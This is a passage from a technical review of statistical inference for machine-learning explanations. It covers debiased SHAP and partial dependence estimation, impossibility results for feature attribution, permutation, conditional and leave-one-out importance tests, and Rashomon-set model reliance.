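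The estimate averages over all pairs of observations, counting each pair twice with the roles swapped. A sample of 1,000 observations has 499,500 pairs, but the pairs share observations, so the standard error still shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, not the number of pairs.

For mean squared SHAP, the theorem requires the error of φ̂ to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and the product of the errors of α̂ and f̂ to shrink faster than 1/√n. Another condition concerns the accuracy of f̂ on the mixed people, so f̂ must still extrapolate even with the correction. If these and some technical conditions hold, the coverage of the usual interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, approaches 95% as the sample grows.

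Mean absolute SHAP is harder to correct because the absolute value has a kink at zero. Its slope is −1 below zero and 1 above it, so a tiny error in φ̂ can reverse the sign of the correction when the SHAP value is close to zero. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ|·tanh(β|φ|), where tanh rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows. With β = 10, a SHAP value of 0.5 counts as 0.49995, and a value of 0.05 counts as 0.023.

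Smoothing adds its own bias, so β has to grow with the sample, but more slowly than √n. The required rate depends on how many SHAP values lie near zero. If their absolute values have a bounded density near zero, apart from a possible share of exact zeros, β has to grow faster than n^(1/4), and the error of φ̂ must then shrink faster than n^(−3/8). Twice differentiability alone guarantees this only for a model with a single feature, but an additive model's rate of n^(−2/5) is just fast enough. The theorem gives growth rates for β but no value for a particular dataset. A researcher who wants a confidence interval has good reason to report mean squared SHAP instead.

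The paper's experiments test how much the correction improves estimates of individual SHAP values. Whitehouse and colleagues simulated five correlated normal features and a non-linear outcome. They trained neural networks to predict the SHAP value of the second feature, with and without a correction for errors in f̂. In one setup, they fitted f̂ on half of the data and φ̂ on the other half. In the other, they fitted both models on all the data.

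| Sample size | Uncorrected, split data: mean squared error | Corrected, all data: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.745 | 0.681 |
| 20,000 | 0.288 | 0.141 |

These figures, averaged over six random seeds, exaggerate the benefit of the correction, because the corrected version also had twice as much data for each model. It had the further advantage of computing density ratios from a normal distribution, which was the correct one. Whitehouse and colleagues do report that the correction improved accuracy consistently. The experiments do not measure the coverage of the confidence intervals, so it is unclear how large a sample the intervals need.

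### Features with no effect

Researchers often want to know whether a feature matters at all, but the theory is weakest on this question. For a feature with no influence on f0, the plug-in estimate of mean absolute SHAP is biased upwards. If the fitted SHAP values are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, the estimate is about 0.8s. Averaging many refits does not remove this bias, so an interval from refits can exclude zero even when the feature is pure noise, as with ALED.

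The corrected formula does not have this upward bias. For such a feature, ψ would be zero if it used f0, and the first two terms for mean squared SHAP would add up to −φ̂(X)². The estimate can therefore be negative, although the true value cannot.

When all the true SHAP values are zero, the leading term of the estimation error vanishes. The remaining error shrinks faster than 1/√n and need not be normally distributed. The estimated standard error also shrinks faster than usual, so the theorem does not establish how often the confidence interval contains zero.

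Whitehouse and colleagues suggest a lower limit for the estimated variance. (Their formula takes the smaller of the estimate and the limit, but the argument requires the larger.) If the feature has no effect, the interval then almost always contains zero in large samples. However, the limit reduces power. With a limit equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.5 and a sample of 1,000 cases, the interval extends at least 0.031 on either side of the estimate, so the analyst cannot distinguish a mean squared SHAP below that from zero. The limit is also arbitrary, and a sensible value depends on the units of the outcome.

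*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) offers a test of whether a feature has zero importance in explaining why a treatment works better for some people than for others. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, it uses the bootstrap to handle the case of no effect. They object that it tests a projection of the SHAP values onto a class of smooth functions, and that this projection can be far from the SHAP values.

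### How much correlation does the theorem allow?

The theorem on average SHAP sizes assumes that the population average of ωS^(2+ε) is finite for some ε > 0, where ωS is the density ratio. This assumption excludes many ordinary datasets, although Whitehouse and colleagues call it "a mild regularity assumption".

Take two standard normal features with correlation ρ > 0, and let u = (x1 + x2)/√2 and v = (x1 − x2)/√2. In the population, u and v are independent with variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. If x1 and x2 came from different people, both variances would be 1. Dividing the two densities gives

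ω = √(1 − ρ²) · exp(−ρu²/(2(1 + ρ))) · exp(ρv²/(2(1 − ρ))).

The factor with u is never greater than 1. The factor with v grows without limit as x1 and x2 move apart. To find the moment of order k, one raises ω to the power k and averages over the population, in which the density of v is proportional to exp(−v²/(2(1 − ρ))). The part that depends on v is

∫ exp((kρ − 1)·v²/(2(1 − ρ))) dv,

which is finite only if kρ < 1. With a negative correlation, u and v swap roles, so the general condition is |ρ| < 1/k. A moment of an order slightly above 2 therefore exists only if the correlation is below 0.5 in absolute value.

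The second moment is (1 − ρ²)/√(1 − 4ρ²). It equals 1.14 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.83 at 0.45 and 3.82 at 0.49, and it is infinite at 0.5 and above. With more than two normal features, the same calculation applies to every way of splitting the features into two groups. In particular, the assumption fails if a linear regression on the other features explains 25% or more of any feature's variance.

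In the earlier worked example, where the correlation is 0.9, a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.5 would have a density ratio of 67. Only about one case in 1,250 has features that far apart. A sample of a few thousand would therefore contain a handful of such cases, and their residuals could dominate the correction. Real measurements have limits, which can make the moment finite, but the ratio can still be extremely large. If both features range from −3 to 3, it exceeds 10^34 when one feature is 3 and the other is −3.

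The condition is sufficient for the theorem, and nobody has shown that it is necessary. For a feature with no effect, for instance, the true weights α are zero whatever the correlation. But the problem is more than a technicality. If f0(x) = x1, the weight for mean squared SHAP works out as

α(x) = x1 + (x1 − ρx2)·ω(x).

If the outcome also has noise of constant variance, the variance formula behind the confidence interval is infinite when the correlation is 0.5 or higher. The theorem on estimating individual SHAP values requires a bounded density ratio, which correlated normal features never have. The correction still reduced the error in the simulation above, which suggests that it can help with these values even when the theorem doesn't apply.

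### Intervals for SHAP at a single point

A doctor may care more about one patient's SHAP values than about an average over all patients. Miftachov and colleagues provide confidence intervals for individual SHAP values. They use conditional SHAP, so their estimand differs from that of Whitehouse and colleagues when features are correlated.

The simplest of their estimators fits a separate regression for every subset of features and inserts the results into the Shapley formula, so ten features require 1,024 regressions. Alternatively, the analyst can fit one regression on all features and average out the features outside each subset, but this requires estimating their conditional distributions. Both versions have the same variance in large samples, but the single regression has the larger bias.

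The error shrinks at the rate n^(−2/(4+p)), because only cases close to the patient in all p features provide information about f0 at that point. Halving the error takes 8 times as much data with two features, 16 times with four and 128 times with ten. Estimating an average over the population can draw on every case, so halving the standard error takes only 4 times as much data.

In large samples, the error of each SHAP value is approximately the error of the full prediction divided by p, the number of features. This is because the full regression has a weight of 1/p in the Shapley formula and the regressions on fewer features converge faster. At a given point, all features therefore have intervals of about the same width, whether they matter or not. These intervals remain valid when the true value is zero, unlike the intervals for average SHAP sizes.

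Because the normal approximation is often poor in small samples, Miftachov and colleagues recommend a wild bootstrap. For each subset of features, the analyst keeps the feature values fixed and multiplies each residual by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Adding the result to a smoothed prediction gives a new outcome, and the analyst refits the regression to these new outcomes. The spread of the resulting SHAP values determines the interval. They prove that the procedure is valid in large samples and report good coverage in simulations. But the proof covers local linear regression, which fits a small weighted regression around each point, and they describe normality for neural networks as an open problem.

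### Partial dependence as a dose-response curve

For PD, researchers can borrow a method from medicine for estimating dose-response curves, which describe the average outcome if everybody received a given dose. In *Nonparametric methods for doubly robust estimation of continuous treatment effects*, Kennedy, Ma and colleagues (2015) study whether hospitals with more nursing hours per patient are less likely to be penalized for readmissions. Under causal assumptions, their curve is the average of f0 when every hospital has the same nursing hours and keeps its other characteristics, which is the formula for population PD. Kennedy and colleagues note that the curve can still be of interest as an adjusted association if the causal assumptions fail, so the method also works for ordinary PD.

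The method first calculates an artificial outcome for each hospital:

ξi = PD(xij; f̂) + [p̂(xij)/p̂(xij | xi,−j)] · (Yi − f̂(xi)).

The first term is the plug-in PD curve at the hospital's own nursing hours, and the second is a weighted residual. The weight is the density ratio ω for the subset that contains only feature j. It compares how common these nursing hours are among all hospitals with how common they are among hospitals that share this hospital's other characteristics. The analyst then smooths the ξi against nursing hours, for example with local linear regression, to get the debiased PD curve.

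The average of ξ at each value of the feature is correct if either f̂ or the density model is correct. With the best amount of smoothing, the curve's error shrinks at the rate n^(−2/5), provided the product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than that. This condition holds if each model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/5). The n^(−2/5) rate does not depend directly on the number of other features. It is slower than 1/√n because each point on the curve depends mainly on hospitals with similar nursing hours.

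Kennedy and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated datasets with a yes/no outcome and four other features. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases, in percentage points, averaged over the curve excluding its extreme ends. Root mean squared errors are in brackets.

| Correctly specified model | Plug-in: bias (error) | Doubly robust: bias (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.65 (2.70) | 1.81 (2.35) |
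| Density only | 2.65 (2.70) | 0.26 (0.86) |
| Outcome only | 0.02 (0.47) | 0.20 (1.21) |
| Both | 0.02 (0.47) | 0.25 (0.78) |

The correction reduced the bias by 90% when the density model was right and the outcome model was wrong, but it made the estimate less accurate when the outcome model was right. All the models in this simulation were logistic regressions, so the table does not show how the method performs with forests or neural networks.

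Smoothing flattens peaks and fills in valleys. Kennedy and colleagues do not remove this bias, so their confidence intervals are for a smoothed version of the curve. Using less smoothing than is optimal would in theory make the bias negligible, but they note that there is little guidance on how to do this in practice.

The method also requires positivity, meaning that every value of the feature has at least some minimum probability density whatever the other features are. Correlated normal features violate this. Even without the formal assumption, the variance formula is finite for two standard normal features only if their correlation is below about 0.71. The limit for SHAP is stricter, at 0.5, because SHAP involves all values of the feature, including extreme ones, and this formula involves only one fixed value. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Doubly Robust Inference on Causal Derivative Effects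 for Continuous Treatments*, extend the approach to the slope of the curve and show that the usual weighted and doubly robust estimators do not converge to the right value when positivity fails.

### ALE curves and average slopes

There appears to be no general debiased estimator for ALE curves. Okoli's bootstrap intervals do not correct for the learner's bias. The closest substitute is in *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition* (Zhang, Chen and Giessing, 2024). Its method estimates the slope of f0 at each dose from cases that actually received about that dose, adds up the slopes along the dose axis, and sets the starting level so that the curve's average equals the mean outcome. Applied to f0, this calculation gives the centred ALE curve plus the mean outcome. *Consumption Stimulus with Digital Coupons* (2025) defines ALE curves by the same running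 integral and uses them to describe how a coupon's effect varies among consumers.

To estimate the dose-response curve, Zhang and colleagues assume that the average slope among cases at a given dose equals the average slope in the whole population. This holds if f0 is additive. In their illustration, the dose depends so strongly on another feature that the data fill only a narrow band. The usual plug-in curve is very unstable there, while their estimate stays close to the true curve. They prove that their bootstrap intervals are valid in large samples, a guarantee that Okoli's intervals lack. But the proof is for kernel smoothing, which averages nearby cases, and does not extend to an arbitrary machine-learning model.

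Debiased estimation is much easier when one number is enough to summarize a feature's effect. The average slope, E[∂f0/∂xj], is the average of the ALE curve's slope over the population, and Zhang and Chen trace methods for estimating it back to 1989. The correction is again a weighted residual. For two standard normal features with correlation ρ, integration by parts gives a weight for x1 of (x1 − ρx2)/(1 − ρ²). The variance of this weight is 1/(1 − ρ²), or 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9, where the variance of the corresponding weights for SHAP and PD is infinite. The average slope avoids infinite variance here because it depends only on tiny changes around real cases. However, it can hide much of a feature's effect, since a U-shaped relationship can have an average slope of zero.

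## Does a large or zero importance score show that a feature matters?

Neither a large nor a near-zero SHAP value or importance score reliably shows whether a feature matters, even to the fitted model. Analysts often conclude from a score near zero that the feature does not matter and from a large one that it does.

### What one SHAP value reveals about a model

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan applicant, who asks whether a higher credit score would have helped. It is tempting to answer from the sign of the SHAP value for credit score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for flexible models such an answer need not be better than a guess. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

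- Completeness: the efficiency axiom under another name, so the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients multiplies a feature's distance from a baseline value by the average slope of the prediction along the straight line from the baseline to the case. Conditional SHAP lacks linearity when features are correlated, because it can assign a nonzero score to a feature that the model does not use.

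The user wants to tell two behaviours apart, for example whether the prediction rises or falls with the feature near a given case. A test is any rule, possibly randomised, that converts the attributions for that case into an answer of "rises" or "falls". Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models whose prediction rises, and its sensitivity is the same quantity over all models whose prediction falls. According to the theorem, specificity and sensitivity never add up to more than 1, a total that a coin toss already reaches with one half on each.

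An example with one feature shows why. If the feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, then by completeness its SHAP value for a case at 0 is the prediction at 0 minus the average prediction.

| Model | Near 0 | Average prediction | SHAP value at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: x | Rises | 0 | 0 |
| B: −x | Falls | 0 | 0 |
| C: x between −0.5 and 0.5, and x − 8(\|x\| − 0.5) outside | Rises | −1 | 1 |

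Models A and B have the same SHAP value although they behave in opposite ways, and model C has a different value from A although the two are identical near 0. One can combine any local behaviour with any SHAP value by changing the function far from the case being explained. If a rule returns "falls" with probability h for a SHAP value of 0, it does so for both A and B, so its sensitivity is at most h and its specificity at most 1 − h. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, since a model can depend on only one of them.

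This is a worst-case result, and the models that a learner actually produces might be kinder. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider an average over simple models such as ax² − x, where a is a standard normal number and the case lies at x = 1. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and mean square 0.5. The SHAP value is then a/2 − 1, which is positive if a exceeds 2, while the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive if a exceeds 0.5. For 29% of the models, a lies between these two limits, so the SHAP value is negative although the prediction rises. The paper gives a general range of 25% to 50% for such errors. (The proposition as printed omits a condition on the feature's mean, without which the range can be wrong.)

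### A near-zero value in a clinical-trial study

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues (2021) as an example of the risk. The study used Shapley values to judge how eligibility criteria affect a trial's hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death with and without the treatment. Bilodeau and colleagues quote the study's statement that criteria with Shapley values near zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival".

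The theorem requires a feature with many possible values, so it does not strictly cover this study if each criterion is either applied or dropped. A criterion that affects the hazard ratio can still have a Shapley value of zero, because its effects can cancel. Suppose criterion A lowers the hazard ratio by 0.1 when applied alone and raises it by 0.1 when criterion B already applies. Its Shapley value is zero, yet dropping it changes the hazard ratio whether or not B applies.

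### Experiments, and the simpler alternative

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks with different random seeds and picked 20 test cases. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. From the resulting predictions, they determined whether increasing the feature raised the prediction on average and whether the prediction was unusually sensitive to it. They then tried to infer both answers from the attributions.

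SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, simpler local methods, such as taking the slope of the prediction at the case being explained, sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

The first task puts SHAP at a disadvantage because the rule used only the attribution's sign and size. In a linear model, a SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean, so it has the opposite sign to the coefficient whenever the feature is below its mean. A user could recover the coefficient exactly by dividing by that deviation. The experiment therefore partly measures the error caused by a naive reading, although Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who have read attributions this way in published work.

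The bank can do better by changing the credit score in the model's input and looking at the new prediction. Doing this for a range of scores gives the applicant's ICE curve. A few evaluations could miss a narrow region where the prediction changes. But if there is a limit on how steep the model can be, a change of a given size needs a region of some minimum width, and the bank can easily calculate the risk of missing it. If that region covers 5% of the range, 59 random evaluations have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

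The number of model evaluations needed to check features jointly grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of an image, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a change of more than 1% in the output with over 90% probability and without false alarms. By comparison, their SHAP approximation for tabular data combined 500 feature subsets with 100 background cases, which requires up to 50,000 evaluations per explained case.

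The theorem does not apply to linear models, or to any class of models too inflexible to behave differently away from the case than near it. It also requires some background data outside the neighbourhood. For very small changes, the slope at the case is a reliable guide, but SHAP remains unreliable because it depends on predictions far from the case. The theorem covers only the attributions for one case. A plot of SHAP values for many cases contains more information, and for an additive model it traces each feature's function exactly.

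### Three scores for two kinds of association

A researcher interested in the population needs to decide what "matters" means. A feature has a marginal association with the outcome Y if knowing it alone changes the distribution of Y. It has a conditional association if knowing it still changes that distribution when all other features are known. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor with several biomarkers. The doctor can use marginal association to find the biomarkers related to the disease, and conditional association to find those that can't be skipped without losing information.

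A feature's marginal association with the outcome doesn't imply a conditional one, or vice versa. A noisy copy of a useful biomarker is associated with the outcome, but not once the biomarker is known. In the earlier example of two coins, where the outcome is 1 if they differ, each coin is associated with the outcome only when the other coin is known.

Three common scores measure how much the expected loss L rises when the analyst removes the information in a feature. For permutation feature importance (PFI) and conditional feature importance (CFI) the formula is

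E[L(Y, f̂(X̃j, X−j))] − E[L(Y, f̂(X))],

where X̃j is a replacement for the feature. PFI shuffles the feature over all cases. CFI draws the replacement from the feature's distribution among cases with the same values of the other features. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) instead trains a second model f̂−j without the feature:

LOCOj = E[L(Y, f̂−j(X−j))] − E[L(Y, f̂(X))].

Ewald and colleagues work out what a non-zero score implies.

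| Score | Non-zero score implies | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| PFI | Marginal association | The feature is independent of the others among cases with the same outcome |
| CFI | Conditional association | Replacements come from the correct conditional distribution |
| LOCO | Conditional association | Both models are the best possible ones for squared error or cross-entropy |

CFI has the most convenient condition because it does not depend on the quality of the model. If the feature has no conditional association with Y, its replacement has the same relationship to Y and the other features as the original, so the expected loss is the same for any f̂. A positive PFI does not imply a marginal association with Y, even when the features are independent. The two coins are independent and neither is marginally associated with the outcome, but each coin determines the other among cases with the same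 outcome, and PFI is positive.

### A large score for an irrelevant feature

Ewald and colleagues give an example in which PFI is large even though the feature is independent of the target. Let the target Y and the feature X1 be independent standard normal variables, let X2 = X1, and let the model be f(x) = x1 − x2. The model always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction, and its mean squared error is the variance of Y, 1. After shuffling X1, the error for each case is Y − X̃1 + X2, which has variance 3 because the three terms are independent and each has variance 1. PFI is therefore 3 − 1 = 2.

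The conditional scores, CFI and LOCO, are both 0. CFI is 0 because, given X2, the only possible replacement for X1 is its original value. LOCO is 0 because the best model without X1 also predicts 0. PFI is large only because shuffling X1 creates impossible cases, which is the same extrapolation problem that PD curves have.

Permutation feature importance (PFI) can be large for features unrelated to the target Y, even when the model is learned from data. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations of five features, including two that were nearly identical and unrelated to Y. A linear model with interactions gave these two the terms 0.36x1 − 0.36x2, which nearly cancel in the data. Shuffling one of the features breaks this cancellation and adds about 2 × 0.36² = 0.26 to a mean squared error of 0.01, so PFI marked both as relevant.

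### A zero score for a relevant feature

A model trained with squared error predicts only the average outcome. Suppose the average of Y equals X2 and X1 determines the spread of Y, as with a drug that makes blood pressure more variable without raising its average. The best model under squared error is f(x) = x2, so PFI, CFI and LOCO are all zero for X1, although X1 carries information about Y. Ewald and colleagues show that a CFI or LOCO of zero implies conditional independence if the models predict the whole distribution of the outcome and are optimal under cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities. Drawing the same conclusion from a PFI of zero requires further independence conditions.

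Redundant features are another common cause of zero scores. If Y equals X1 plus noise and X2 is an exact copy of X1, removing either feature alone does not make the best model's predictions worse. CFI and LOCO are therefore zero for both features, even though dropping both would remove all the information the model uses to predict Y. PFI depends on which of several equally good models the learner returns. With standardised features, it is 2 for X1 and 0 for X2 if the model uses only X1, and 0.5 for each if the model averages them.

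A nonzero score can also look like zero on a plot. In the five-feature simulation, the outcome was X4 + X5 + X4·X5 plus noise, and X4 was a noisy copy of X3. Ewald and colleagues list only X5 as conditionally associated with the outcome. But X4 is also in the formula, and leaving it out would raise the lowest achievable mean squared error from about 0.01 to 0.03. Leaving out X5 would raise it by about 2. Their chart scales every score to the largest one, so X4's bar is about 1% as long as the longest bar.

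### Why PFI and LOCO disagree about bicycles

The bike-sharing data give the number of bicycles rented on each of 731 days, along with 12 features such as temperature, season and wind speed. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest that explained 90% of the variance in test data, then ranked the features by PFI and by LOCO. Temperature and season were among the top six in both rankings, but the order and some of the other top-six features differed.

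The disagreement is what one would expect from correlated features. Suppose a linear model is correct, the features are normal, and feature j has coefficient β and variance σ². Let R² be the share of its variance that a regression on the other features explains. Under squared error,

PFI = 2β²σ², CFI = 2β²σ²(1 − R²), LOCO = β²σ²(1 − R²).

In a made-up case, β²σ² is 5 for temperature and 1 for wind speed, and season and month explain 90% of the variance in temperature but none in wind speed. PFI is then 10 for temperature and 2 for wind speed, while LOCO is 0.5 for temperature and 1 for wind speed, which reverses the order. Both rankings are valid, because PFI measures how strongly this model responds to each feature and LOCO measures how much accuracy a forecaster would lose without that feature.

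From the LOCO scores, Ewald and colleagues conclude that at least weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday are conditionally associated with rentals. This seems too confident, because their own result requires both models to be optimal, which is unlikely for a random forest with default settings trained on a few hundred days, and the scores have no confidence intervals.

### Tests and their null hypotheses

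Several tests assess whether a score differs from zero by more than chance, and they have different null hypotheses. *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) develops the conditional predictive impact (CPI), a form of CFI with a significance test. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proposes a test based on residuals. Williamson and Feng average a feature's contribution over subsets of the other features.

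| Test | Null hypothesis | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO, two fixed models | For a typical new case, the model without the feature does no worse | Independent test cases |
| LOCO, population | The best possible predictions are equally accurate without the feature | Both models' errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4) |
| CPI | The model predicts no better with the feature than with an artificial substitute | The substitutes have the correct distribution |
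| Generalised covariance measure | The residuals of the feature and the outcome are uncorrelated | The product of two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n |
| Shapley importance | The feature's average contribution is at most a chosen threshold δ | The model for every subset has an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) |

In the simplest version of leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which Lei and colleagues published in 2018, the analyst uses one part of the data to train models with and without the feature. A sign test or a Wilcoxon test then compares their losses on the other part. The Wilcoxon test also uses the ranks of the differences in loss. Ewald and colleagues note that the conclusion applies only to models from that one training set.

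The usual normal approximation for the population version of LOCO breaks down when a feature adds nothing, as it does for mean squared SHAP. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2025) gives the variance of the LOCO estimate as the variance of the difference in squared error between the models with and without the feature. If the feature adds nothing, the two optimal models are identical and this variance is zero. Estimating each model's accuracy on a separate half of the data avoids the problem but makes the estimate less precise.

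**Conditional predictive impact.** The artificial substitutes are called knockoffs. They must meet two conditions. Exchanging any set of features for their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must contain no information about Y beyond what the real features contain. The test then takes four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
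2. For each test case, compute the loss with the real feature and again with its knockoff.
3. Subtract the first loss from the second and average the differences.
4. Divide the average by its standard error and apply a one-sided t-test.

For small samples, Watson and Wright replace the t-test with Fisher's exact test, which compares the average difference between the two losses with the averages obtained by swapping the losses within cases.

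The simulations used 10,000 datasets, each with 1,000 observations of ten correlated normal features, and tested linear regression, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. CPI's false-positive rate stayed at the nominal 5% with all four learners. Its power reached 100% for the larger effects, except with linear regression on non-linear data. LOCO produced too many false positives with a neural network on non-linear data. These conditions favoured CPI because its knockoff generator assumed normal features, which the simulated data had.

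Watson and Wright warn that CPI can fail if the knockoffs are poor or the model is misspecified. Poor knockoffs are the more serious problem. With exact knockoffs, a misspecified model reduces power but doesn't create systematic false positives, for the same reason that CFI is zero for any model when there is no conditional association. Good knockoffs are hardest to generate for datasets that mix numerical and categorical features, and *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) calls this "the sticking point".

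An application to the Boston housing data shows that power depends on the model. The share of old homes significantly improved the predictions of a support vector machine but had almost no impact in a linear regression. Watson and Wright suspect an interaction with the number of rooms, which Goldstein and colleagues also saw signs of in their ICE curves.

To apply the **generalised covariance measure**, the analyst predicts the feature from all other features, predicts the outcome from those same features, multiplies the two residuals for each case, and tests whether the products average zero. This requires no conditional sampling, but it can miss symmetric relationships. For example, if Y = X² plus noise and X is symmetric around zero, the average product is zero. The non-linear effects in Watson and Wright's simulation were symmetric in this way, and the test had almost no power to detect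 them.

Zheng and Raskutti prove that the average product is always more efficient than LOCO in a linear model, so it is the better choice for linear effects. If the feature is standard normal and independent of the others, its coefficient is 0.5 and the noise variance is 1, their formula implies that LOCO needs three times as many cases to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio. This is because the average product is proportional to the coefficient, while the LOCO score is proportional to its square, which is much smaller for weak effects.

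**Shapley importance.** Williamson and Feng take the best accuracy achievable with each subset of features, for example the share of variance explained, and use the Shapley formula to average how much feature j adds. In the example of two identical features, each receives half of the explained variance, whereas LOCO gives both zero. A positive value therefore means that the feature improves accuracy when added to some subset, possibly the empty one. It does not imply that the feature is associated with the outcome given the other features. In their simulation with 200 features, one had an importance of about 0.04 only because it was correlated with a feature that affected the outcome.

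The estimate does not need the kind of correction term that SHAP requires. The optimal model has the highest accuracy, so a small error in the model lowers accuracy only by roughly the square of that error, which is negligible if the error shrinks at the rate required in the table. The analyst can also train models on a random sample of feature subsets, with a sample size proportional to n, instead of on every subset. For 4,000 intensive-care patients with 37 features, this required only 119 different subsets and took two hours, though the confidence intervals were still wide.

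### No test works without assumptions

Every test of conditional association in the table relies on assumptions about the features or the regressions, and a better method would still need such assumptions. Shah and Peters prove that if the other features are continuous, a test that keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% under every distribution where conditional independence holds has at most 5% power against every alternative. Ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time would give at least as much power.

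The intuition is that a continuous feature has unlimited decimal places, so the distant decimals of X2 could encode the exact value of X1. Whatever relationship a researcher observes between X1 and Y, a process with this encoding could produce nearly the same data, and X1 would then add no information about Y once X2 is known. No finite sample can rule this out, so the researcher has to assume it doesn't happen, for example by assuming that the regression functions are smooth.

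Shah and Peters note two exceptions where conditional independence can be tested. If the other features have only a few possible combinations of values, the researcher can test for association within each combination. A test is also possible if the distribution of the feature given the others is known, as it is when an experimenter has randomised the feature. Marginal association is much easier to test. The researcher can shuffle the feature and recalculate any measure of association. This test is valid without assumptions about the distribution and does not need a machine-learning model. Ewald and colleagues also suggest testing marginal association directly.

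### What the software offers

The R package xplainfi, which Burk and colleagues presented in 2026, implements PFI, CFI, LOCO, importance scores for groups of features, and SAGE, which uses the Shapley formula to divide a model's predictive accuracy among its features. For conditional scores, the user can choose between several ways of sampling replacements, and the choice affects the scores. On the bike-sharing data, two packages that both assumed normally distributed features gave different CFI scores for year and working day, probably because those two features are categorical.

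One of their worked examples has 5,000 observations, and the outcome is 2x1 + x3 plus a little noise. Feature x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1 but no effect of its own, and x4 is unrelated to everything. The table shows results for random forests, with p-values corrected for testing four features.

| Feature | PFI | CPI | CPI p-value | LOCO p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6.67 | 3.06 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
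| x2 | 0.15 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 0.00000002 |
| x3 | 1.82 | 1.87 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| x4 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.40 | < 10^(−32) |

CPI gives the right answer for all four features. For x1, the formulas for a linear model give a PFI of 8 and a CFI of 2.88, reasonably close to the estimates. LOCO, with a Wilcoxon test on two fixed forests, finds very strong evidence that x2 and even x4 matter. Its null hypothesis is false because the forests without these features predict slightly worse. This is probably because the software by default considers two randomly chosen features at each split when there are four features, but only one when there are three, so leaving out any feature weakens the forest. The tiny p-values therefore reflect a real difference between the fitted forests, but they are not evidence that x2 or x4 matters in the population.

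Burk and colleagues also compared their scores with those of other packages and found close agreement except in a few cases, such as the bike-sharing one. Agreement between implementations shows that the code computes the intended score, but it is little evidence that the intervals are accurate. Burk and colleagues left out confidence intervals for SAGE because the coverage of those intervals is unclear, and they describe the corrected intervals for refits as experimental for every score except PFI.

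## Do equally accurate models yield the same explanation?

Two models can predict equally well but rely on different features, so an analyst's findings can depend on which one the software returned. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. Intervals computed from refits do not capture this variation between models, because every refit uses the same learner. For example, ridge regression gives two identical features equal coefficients in every refit.

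### The set of near-optimal models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study all the good models together. They choose a class of models, such as all linear functions of the features, a reference model that predicts well, and a tolerance ε. The set of near-optimal models, or Rashomon set, contains every model f in the class with

E[L(Y, f(X))] ≤ E[L(Y, fref(X))] + ε,

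where L is the loss and fref the reference model. For each model, they express permutation importance as a ratio, which they call model reliance:

MR(f) = expected loss after shuffling the feature / expected loss before.

A model reliance (MR) of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and an MR of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the loss. Model class reliance (MCR) is the range from the lowest to the highest MR in the near-optimal set. If even the highest MR is close to 1, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, whereas if the lowest is well above 1, every good model does.

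Suppose the outcome is x1 plus noise with variance 1, and x2 has no effect of its own. Both features are standardised, with a correlation of 0.95. The class contains all linear models b1·x1 + b2·x2, the reference is the best of them, and the tolerance is 10%. The mean squared error of such a model is

1 + (b1 − 1)² + b2² + 1.9·(b1 − 1)·b2,

and shuffling x1 adds 2b1(1 − 0.95b2) to it. Four of the near-optimal models are:

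| Model | Mean squared error | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.000 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 1.025 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x2 | 1.100 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 2·x1 − x2 | 1.100 | 8.1 | 2.7 |

Over the whole set, MCR ranges from 1.0 to 8.1 for x1 and from 1.0 to 2.7 for x2, counting values slightly below 1 as 1. So for each feature, there is an accurate model that does not rely on it.

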